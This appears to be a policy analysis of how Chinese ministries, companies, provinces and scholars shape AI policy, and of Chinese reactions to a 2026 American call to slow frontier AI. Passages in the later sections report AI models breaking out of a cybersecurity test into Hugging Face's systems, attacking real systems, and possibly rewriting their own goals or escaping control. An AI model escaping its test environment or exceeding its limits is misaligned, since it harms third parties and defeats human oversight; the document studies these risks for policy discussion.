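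Xi held a larger meeting with private businesses on 17 February. Liang attended, as did Jack Ma of Alibaba, Pony Ma of Tencent and Qi Xiangdong, one of the cybersecurity executives in the CPPCC. Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* lists the six official speakers, who came from Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the robot maker Unitree, the electronics company Xiaomi, a chip firm and an agricultural group. Liang, Qi and the two Mas were not among them.

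State media at first published only Xi's remarks. Four days later, *People's Daily* summarised the founders' speeches, which were mostly reassuring, according to Brenda Goh of Reuters. The quoted remarks included no requests. Lei Jun of Xiaomi said that under Xi's leadership there was "nothing that cannot be overcome", and Ren Zhengfei of Huawei told Xi that worries about China's lack of home-grown chips and operating systems had eased.

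An unverified, apparently leaked version of Ren's speech that spread on Chinese social media was more pessimistic than the public one. In it, he called the sector's successes "superficial" and the next five years a "window of life and death" for Chinese technology, according to Trivium China's *Huawei founder says China tech sector in danger* (2025). He also said that private companies must do more research on core technology. If the leak is genuine, Xi heard a much blunter warning than the public did.

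Xi told officials to give private companies fairer access to markets and financing, deal with overdue payments and stop arbitrary fines. On the same day the NPC's leaders scheduled another review of a law to promote the private economy. The draft had gone to the legislature at the end of 2024, so the founders can't have prompted the law at this meeting, though they may have lobbied for it earlier.

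Attendance is poor evidence of influence, partly because the leaders choose whom to invite. Xi's earlier meetings with entrepreneurs, in 2018 and 2020, also came when business confidence was low and were partly meant to restore it. Liang's presence signaled to other companies and investors that the leadership approved of DeepSeek, whether or not he spoke.

In January 2026 Li Qiang held another symposium, on the drafts of the Work Report and the Five-Year Plan. Yan Junjie, founder of the AI company MiniMax, spoke, as did the head of CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute. Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier* translates the readout, which attributes no suggestions to either of them. The Work Report in March called for faster adoption of AI agents, which suited companies like MiniMax. Judging whether Yan had any effect would require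 comparing the March report with the January draft, which officials circulated to regions and departments.

### What companies got on chips

Companies' influence is easier to judge in the case of Nvidia's H200 chips, because the companies wanted something specific. The Trump administration decided to allow exports of the H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the chip it had previously allowed. Alibaba and ByteDance hoped to buy it. According to online commentary in China described in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Chinese officials feared long-term dependence on American technology.

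The NDRC and the industry ministry reportedly summoned Alibaba and other large companies to ask how many chips they needed. Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?* says one condition for approval was that purchases not undermine China's long-term goal of self-sufficiency. Beijing eventually let a few important foundation model developers buy H200s but limited imports, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*.

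The companies got part of what they wanted, but the ministries still made the decision. Officials needed help from the companies because only they knew how short of chips they were. The decision probably matters more for AGI than either symposium, since developers can use such chips to train their most advanced models.

Success can also bring a company under closer control. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, Zhejiang provincial authorities reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's leadership and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that companies that had been fairly free to set their own policies on frontier AI safety may now hesitate to depart from what the Party seems to want.

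Scholars used to describe Chinese policy as the product of a fragmented system in which central and local bodies pursued conflicting aims. Adam Bartley argues that this view has become less convincing as the Party treats strategic technologies as a matter of national security. DeepSeek's experience fits his argument, but local governments still have plenty of freedom to spend money on AI.

### Why provinces compete

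The Party controls provincial leaders' careers, and a national AI target gives them a way to show their superiors that they are competent by building something visible, such as a data centre or industrial park. Provinces also compete for investment. These incentives would exist even if local officials had no opinion about AGI.

Guangxi, in southern China, plays a minor part in the country's AI industry, but Fu reports that its Party secretary declared it "cannot be absent" from the sector. Using models from Hangzhou or Beijing might be cheaper for Guangxi than building its own industry, but its leaders could look passive if every other province had an AI plan and they did not. Wang Yong, a Peking University economist, says some local governments now consider it outdated to keep developing traditional industries.

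Other provinces have responded to the same pressure by setting numerical targets. Liaoning, in the north-east, responded to AI Plus with a plan for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027, centred on the cities of Shenyang and Dalian. Local governments and state-owned companies also hurried to install DeepSeek's models in 2025, although many were already heavily in debt.

Local governments compete mainly with money. *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, from Stanford University's research centre SCCEI, finds that 48% of city governments' industrial policies include subsidies. The central government relies more on regulation and control of market access, which appear in 42% of its policies. These figures cover all industries, but they help explain why Beijing can announce a direction for AI and then struggle to control total spending on it.

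Local officials can also act before the centre has settled its policy, as they did with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became extremely popular in China in early 2026. In March 2026, Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported that Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, had proposed subsidies and financing of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for companies that built notable OpenClaw applications. A district of Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for uses in manufacturing. Both districts presented their drafts as part of AI Plus.

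Central regulators were warning about OpenClaw's access to personal data. Government agencies and state-owned companies had reportedly been warned not to install the agent on work devices, according to China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom*. KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments* reports that Longgang still held an "OpenClaw conference" on 14 March, where engineers from the start-up Moonshot AI installed the software for free.

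The districts were not clearly defying Beijing, since Wuxi's draft required cloud platforms to block OpenClaw from sensitive data, and China Policy thought the central authorities were tacitly allowing local experiments. But by the time the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued their policy on agents in May, people were already using agents widely and some local governments were paying to expand that use.

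### Xi's question about duplication

In July 2025 Xi complained at a meeting on urban development that officials always proposed the same few kinds of project: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked. *People's Daily* put the question on its front page. Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025), a Bloomberg report, notes that state media usually publish more formal remarks.

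The question makes sense given the state of the economy. Nominal growth had fallen to 3.9% in the second quarter, the lowest outside the pandemic since records began in 1993. Electric-vehicle makers were using less than half their production capacity. In energy storage, 26 provinces had set 2025 targets that added up to more than twice the national target.

In March 2024, Xi told local governments to choose new industries that suited their conditions and to avoid "industry bubbles". Tan Tieniu gave a similar warning at the Two Sessions about a year later, so Tan is unlikely to have been the source of Xi's concern.

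In August 2025 a *People's Daily* commentary told local governments to build on their own strengths, and officials said that AI Plus must avoid "disorderly competition and blind expansion", according to Fu. Xi repeated the warning to ministers and provincial leaders in January 2026, when some Chinese data centres were already idle, according to Tom's Hardware.

Xi's question, which listed AI alongside electric cars, was about how many provinces should build an AI industry. Fu takes it as a sign that Party elites increasingly recognise the dangers of unchecked AI development, but it shows recognition of only one danger, wasted money. Xi was not asking how capable AI systems should become or whether they could escape human control.

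The two concerns can call for opposite policies. If officials stopped weaker provinces from building data centres and sent the chips to a few leading laboratories, China would waste less money and might reach AGI sooner. People who fear loss of control would have little reason to welcome that. Chinese officials who worry about dangerous AI ask for different things, such as the ability to detect and block an agent's actions.

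The warnings about waste did not lead to a general cut in spending either. China was preparing to invest about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) in new data centres over five years, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa in 2026. In June that year, the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI and telecoms networks. Wang Peng, a Beijing researcher, told Global Times that the focus was shifting from expanding computing capacity to improving its quality and efficiency (*China's top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure*, 2026).

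### How much power scholars have by comparison

Scholars have less direct power over AI than any of these groups, though they have some advantages in knowledge and reputation.

| Group | Budget | Enforcement | Technical knowledge | Access to leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministries | Large, especially the NDRC's | Can write rules and punish companies | Uneven; they rely on institutes and companies | Regular, through reporting lines |
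| Companies | Their own money, sometimes with state support | None, but they decide what to build | Best on their own models | By invitation |
| Local governments | Subsidies and investment funds | Local | Often limited | Through the Party hierarchy |
| Scholars | Mostly dependent on others | Little beyond ethics reviews | Strong on research and long-term risks | Through committees, lectures and personal standing |

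Provinces and companies have larger budgets than professors, so they can do more when their advice fails. A professor whose warning about AGI is ignored by a ministry can write another article. A province may build a data centre even if the ministry ignores its request for help, and a company can keep training larger models without winning any policy argument, as long as it has the chips and stays within the rules.

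Scholars have an advantage in technical knowledge. Companies know more about their own unreleased models but have an incentive not to publicize the dangers. A ministry that wants a second opinion therefore has to look outside the companies, and scientists such as Andrew Yao have the standing to give one. Some experts also run laboratories or companies, which gives them money and staff.

Foreigners may overestimate the scholars' power because they meet scholars so often. Sheehan notes that the Chinese people best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power in the system, and that powerful people often don't have the experience or desire to talk to them. He was writing about officials and institutions, but the point applies at least as well to scientists who attend international safety meetings.

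Experts probably have the best chance of getting a proposal adopted if they find an agency that would gain from it. Testing AI agents, for example, gives the CAC more authority and the industry ministry's institutes more work. A general slowdown in AGI research would win support much less easily. The CAC might be willing to enforce one, but the NDRC, the industry ministry, the leading companies and ambitious provinces would all have something to lose.

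## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI development

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic, an American AI company, called for slower development of the most capable models, and the heads of two rival companies backed him. Chinese officials, newspapers and scientists all responded to this proposal, so their responses are a fairly direct test of whether China's experts and its leadership want different things. Most rejected the proposal, but they objected to different parts of it, and one scientist who opposed a general slowdown was willing to restrict AI systems that could rewrite their own goals.

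### A slowdown that depended on staying ahead

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on the weekend of 12 September. He was worried partly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI supported him.

Amodei did not want American companies to give up their lead over China, however. Zilan Qian, who studies AI development and regulation in China at the research organisation GovAI, quotes his reasoning in ChinaTalk. He argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. If American companies were eight months ahead, for example, they could spend up to eight months on extra caution, and they would have less time if Chinese developers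 narrowed the gap.

Amodei therefore wanted the lead to be as large as possible. Qi (2026) reported for Global Times, in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, that he urged the US government to tighten controls on chip exports to China and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of someone else's. The plan relied partly on holding China back to buy time for the slowdown. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists global cooperation among the essay's three steps, but China would have been cooperating with people who wanted to deny it chips. A Chinese official could share all of Amodei's fears about self-improving AI and still reject the plan.

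The condition creates a problem for Americans too. Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She suspects the real answer is "the larger, the better", in which case the slowdown might never start. She also thinks China is too short of advanced chips and memory to exploit an American slowdown, and that its plentiful electricity can't make up for this. If she is right, American companies could slow down without new restrictions on China. But her argument depends on China staying short of chips, and existing American controls contribute to that shortage.

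Estimates of the lead also vary. Qian relies on benchmarks of general ability, on which Chinese models have stayed months behind. Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models was only 2.7%. Both could be right, since a small difference in scores can take months to close, but such different measures of the lead make it hard to plan a slowdown around it.

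### The Foreign Ministry and the newspapers

On 14 September a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about the calls for a slowdown and the claim that a Chinese advantage in AI could "pose grave danger" to the world. Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that all parties should promote open and inclusive development of AI. He added that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hinder global governance, according to Chen (2026) in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*.

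Guo's answer was almost entirely about the rivalry between the two countries. In his published remarks, he did not defend the current speed of frontier AI development or deny that it was dangerous. The reporter's question had combined a safety proposal with an accusation against China, and he responded mainly to the accusation.

A *China Daily* editorial was blunter the same day. It called the executives' proposal "self-serving" and a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The editorial argued that controls on chips and equipment had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models, so the Americans were now trying to restrict software. It compared the three companies to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.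 But it also supported cooperation between China and the United States "where neither can manage the consequences alone" and welcomed the planned talks on AI safety.

*Global Times* had attacked Amodei's essay in an editorial before the ministry spoke, accusing him of trying to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance, Mint reports. It also argued that removing China from global AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control". So even the most hostile Chinese reply treated loss of control as a real danger. The argument has some force, because laboratories that hide their failures from each other may repeat each other's accidents. But it doesn't address the possibility that more competition at the frontier could also make an accident more likely.

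Mint likens Beijing's response to that of Donald Trump, who dismissed the executives' warnings as a "hoax". The two responses are alike only in their hostility to the executives. Trump denied the danger, whereas the Chinese standards body TC260 warned about recursive self-improvement, the process that had worried Amodei, in the safety framework it published on the day of the *China Daily* editorial.

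The framework was not a reply to Amodei. A new edition comes out every September, and its drafters could hardly have written this one in the two days after his essay appeared. It shows what Chinese regulators think about the technology more reliably than the editorials do, because the regulators had formed this view before anyone asked them to agree or disagree with an American company. The editorials are more useful as evidence of what Beijing wanted foreigners to hear, since *China Daily*, for example, writes in English largely for foreign readers.

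*Global Times* also ran two reports on what "Chinese experts" thought of the dispute. They quoted a telecoms analyst, two trade researchers and a professor of American studies, so they reveal little about what AI scientists think. The most useful point came from the professor, Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who warned that countries could use AI governance to lock in their existing technological advantages, Chen reports. This objection would apply to any freeze while one country was ahead, even if the freeze's supporters were sincere about safety.

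The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua was more cynical, telling Qi that no company would actually slow down and that each wanted the others to do so while it kept going. Amodei and Altman have since written that their companies slowed internal development, and Altman said this put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. These are the companies' own accounts, but they count somewhat against Ma's prediction.

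### Chinese companies and self-improvement

Senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not asked for a slowdown, according to the Bloomberg reporting in Mint. They also rejected one in 2023, when Musk and others asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4. Du Lan, a senior vice-president of the voice-recognition company iFlytek, said then that her company did not want to see "a stop or slowdown". China Daily (2023) reports that other leading Chinese technology companies took the same position and promised to develop AI responsibly instead.

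The 2023 letter did not make the pause depend on keeping America ahead of China, so the companies' refusal suggests they would have opposed the 2026 proposal even without Amodei's condition. They also had an obvious commercial reason to object, since they were trying to catch up.

Some Chinese developers are openly working towards self-improving AI, which Amodei wanted to slow. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Automated research would be especially attractive to a company with few researchers, and Qian notes that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

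The same post gives its writer's impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, that would help explain why their executives discuss self-improvement so calmly. An engineer who expects self-improvement to produce a better programming assistant has less to fear than one who expects it to continue until people can no longer follow what the system is doing.

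### "Better slow than sorry"

The prominent Chinese scientist Zeng Yi recommended a slower pace in the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, in February 2026, seven months before Amodei did. In an interview about superintelligence with Peng Fei, a commentator for the paper, Zeng discussed the usual method of teaching a model human values, which is to train it on people's judgements of its answers. He said that this method would probably not work on a superintelligence and that new ones were urgently needed. He concluded that it would be better to slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush and lead humanity into a danger from which it could not recover, according to People's Daily (2026). China Daily published the English version as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry".

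Zeng's proposal was easier for the Party to publish than Amodei's would have been. He wanted an effective international body to coordinate AI governance, and he said developed countries with the most advanced technology had a particular duty to prevent reckless development. He also recommended Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative to the rest of the world. In those passages, he did not ask China to slow down first. Peng's question had suggested that some developed countries were developing AI as fast as they could, so readers could easily conclude that it was mainly Americans who needed to slow down.

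The interview shows that editors at the Central Committee's newspaper thought the idea acceptable to print, but not that the leadership agreed with it. Other Party publications put more emphasis on the danger of being slow. In May, Yu Xiaohui, who heads the industry ministry's research institute CAICT, wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* that Xi had called accelerating AI a strategic question for China. After Xi said in July that AI should run both fast and steadily, two researchers at a Party theory centre in Fujian province explained the phrase in *People's Daily*. They wrote that speed without steadiness was reckless and steadiness without speed was stagnation. They argued that because AI tends to be winner-takes-all, a country that is one step slow may lose control of its own position.

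That last argument is the strongest one in these Party texts for developing AI quickly, and it resembles Amodei's concern about losing the American lead. If leaders in both countries believe it, neither side will want to slow down first, however seriously their scientists take the risks.

In a July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, a writer using the name Zhong Yan tried to combine the two concerns. OpenAI's models had just broken out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zhong Yan wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction. The writer quoted Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI would escape control completely, but also gave the sceptical view of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist.

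Zhong Yan concluded that people must certainly not refuse to develop and use AI, but should speed up its governance while they do. The commentary said that leading companies should proceed with prudence and that developers should define what agents are allowed to decide. It blamed the Hugging Face attack on America's market-first approach, and criticised the European Union for regulating so strictly that it held back innovation. This leaves open whether development should slow down, because a company that took "prudence" seriously might well have to delay a model without refusing to develop AI.

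### The *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion

On 16 November *Qiushi* itself published a much starker warning in an article about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself so quickly that its abilities far exceed those of humans. According to jacquesthibs, the article warned that AI could then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slower development.

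The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" was 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers took to mean a looser "intelligence burst". 爆发 can also describe an outbreak or a sudden surge, so a reader could understand the phrase as rapid progress in AI generally. The ambiguity matters little for the warning, because AI whose goals threaten human survival is alarming under either reading.

Matt Sheehan called the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The article may still have given only the journal's own view and signalled no change in policy. Both readings can be true, because officials can allow such a warning in a senior Party publication without changing what they tell ministries to do.

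The article's weight depends largely on who wrote it. *Qiushi* publishes Xi's speeches, but it also publishes economists, heads of research institutes and commentators such as Wen Ping, a pen name used in July for an essay on keeping technology as a human tool. An article by a Politburo member would be close to a statement of policy, while one by a professor would mainly show that the editors considered the subject fit for discussion. Either way, the argument carries more weight in the Party's theory journal than in a technical framework or at a foreign conference. Officials read the journal for guidance on how to think about a problem, and worried scientists can now cite the article.

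Official documents had already raised the idea that AI could threaten human survival. In September, TC260 had asked regulators to act promptly on such threats. The placement of the idea was new, and it followed months in which the subject had become harder to ignore, as American companies disclosed that their models were attacking real systems and Amodei's essay made self-improvement a diplomatic issue.

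Chinese scientists may have had some influence on the article too. Zeng had told *People's Daily* in February that the real long-term challenge was to align superintelligence with human expectations, which is close to the danger described in *Qiushi*. But anyone writing in Chinese about AI alignment might use that phrase, and events in America could explain the timing equally well. If the leadership repeats the warning in a Politburo readout or a State Council document, the case for a change of policy will be much stronger than it was in November.

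### What Xi and Trump agreed

Xi was due to meet Trump for a summit in Washington ten days after the Foreign Ministry criticised the American executives. According to The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, the two governments afterwards announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. Neither arrangement, as described, required either country to slow AI development.

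An incident mechanism needs a definition of an incident. If a model in a Shanghai laboratory broke out of its test environment but damaged nothing, Chinese officials might consider it a successful test of the safeguards, and American officials a near miss. The two sides would also have to decide how to treat a model that attacked computers in a third country. Without an agreed definition, a government could keep an embarrassing event to itself and claim to have followed the rules.

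Xi and Trump met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. As jacquesthibs notes, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little. "Joint guardrails" is Trump's phrase, so it is weak evidence of what Xi thought he had promised. Bessent's description is more specific, but keeping humans involved in military decisions would not limit how capable AI systems could become.

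By December the status of the September arrangements was unclear. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen, according to *South China Morning Post* reporting in *The Free Press Journal*.

The summits show that Beijing objected to Amodei's plan but not to all cooperation with Americans on AI safety. Xi was willing to have his government discuss the risks with another government, in a forum that included China from the start. China also gave up little by making the commitments, since it could notify Washington of accidents and still train its next models as fast as its chip supply allowed.

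### The Hong Kong forum

Several of China's senior AI advisers gave their views on 2 December at a forum in Hong Kong organised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. By then Amodei had published another essay, with five principles for AI legislation that included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Much of the discussion was about self-improvement, and the panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with it, according to The Free Press Journal's summary of a *South China Morning Post* report.

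Gao Wen was the most direct, saying "Development is paramount." The Russian news agency TASS relayed a longer version, in which he argued against restrictions that would hold back AI just because of one fear or another. He wanted regulators to concentrate on making systems reliable and trustworthy. Gao advises the government on AI as a member of the national strategic advisory committee, and he directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which a slowdown would affect.

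Gao's opening phrase closely resembles the leadership's language. TC260's drafters had called AI innovation the "first priority" in September, and Party officials have long talked about development in similar terms. He was more likely repeating the official line than shaping it.

Gao would, however, accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or independently rewrite their own goals. This exception could cover a good deal of recursive self-improvement, depending on how strictly a regulator interpreted it, because a system that redesigns its own training could easily exceed what its makers intended. A strict interpretation would come close to the red line that Huang Tiejun, Xue Lan and other scientists endorsed in Beijing in 2024, which would forbid AI to improve itself without explicit human approval. Under a loose interpretation, a company could write self-improvement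 into the design and then claim that the system had stayed within its limits.

Amodei wanted to limit how fast AI advances, while Gao wanted to limit only certain abilities. Gao's approach would hold back much less useful work, because companies could keep building better models for hospitals and factories. But it works only if developers can recognise a dangerous ability before the system uses it.

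Xue Lan, who moderated the session, warned that developers might fail to foresee the moment when a leading model breaks through its limits, according to The Free Press Journal. If he is right, a rule that applies only once a system has crossed a threshold could take effect too late. Developers would need a safety margin, perhaps by stopping for tests well before they expected trouble, and frequent stops would slow them down. Xue is not reported to have drawn that conclusion or to have supported the American proposal.

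Gong Ke, who heads an institute that studies China's AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI development, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, which combines strict safety rules with steady innovation, and said AI was an engineering system made by humans, not an uncontrollable force of nature. Gong called for mandatory incident reporting and wanted China and the United States to put their new mechanism into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident.

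The aviation comparison supports stricter rules than Gong's appeal to the market might suggest. Regulators must certify a new aircraft model before it enters service, and they can ground the whole fleet after a crash. Aviation has also learned from accidents that killed hundreds of people at most. Learning this way is tolerable only if someone is still able to investigate after the first serious failure. Gong's demand for compulsory reports is more practical, because the reports would give regulators some of the evidence on which he wants to base the pace of development.

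Only three people expressed these views, including the discussion's chair, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese AI scientists as a whole think about slowing down. Zeng, who had asked for a slower pace in February, was not among the speakers quoted. There is little sign that officials used the panel to send a message to the Chinese public. Xinhua's report from Hong Kong covered the forum's theme and the university leaders' speeches but did not mention the dispute.

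### Opposition to the terms or to slowing down?

The experts and officials agreed on several points. None of those who replied wanted to help preserve an American lead, and nobody proposed that China slow down alone. Regulators, a writer in the Party's theory journal and several scientists took seriously the possibility that self-improving AI could escape control. Like Xi, Gao and Gong supported cooperation with the United States.

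Zhong Yan and Zeng disagreed about what to do if AI advances faster than the rules. Premier Li Qiang had warned at the "Summer Davos" business conference that the world risked "losing control" of technologies such as AI if governments were too slow to regulate them, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*. Li and Zhong Yan both recommended faster regulation. Zeng was willing to slow the technology as well.

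Li's answer seems sufficient for most uses of AI. Officials can write a rule on deepfakes in a few months if they want to. The answer is less convincing for superintelligence, because the necessary scientific knowledge is lacking. If Zeng is right that current alignment methods will fail, a government that regulates quickly would still not know what to require. It could ban the research, slow it, or hope that somebody finds a better method in time.

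Beijing might accept some form of slowdown even though it rejected Amodei's plan. The plan asked China to accept permanent second place and tighter restrictions on its chips, and even a government that wanted slower AI development could have refused those terms. *People's Daily* also printed Zeng's interview, which suggests that a Chinese scientist can publicly propose slowing down if the proposal applies to superintelligence everywhere.

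There is still little reason to think the leadership would have accepted better terms. Chinese companies rejected a pause in 2023, when nobody had linked it to an American lead. Party writers argued for speed before Amodei's essay appeared, and even the alarming article in *Qiushi* contained no call for a slower pace. An equal slowdown would also leave China about as far behind as before, a position the leadership has spent years trying to avoid.

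A narrow restriction on self-improving systems has better prospects in China than a general slowdown. Gao could support such a restriction without abandoning his view that development comes first, and regulators have already described the danger. A proposal that placed the same limit on both countries' laboratories and left out the export controls would be a harder test for Chinese officials, who would then have to say what they think about the speed of AI development. Guo did not need to do so in September.
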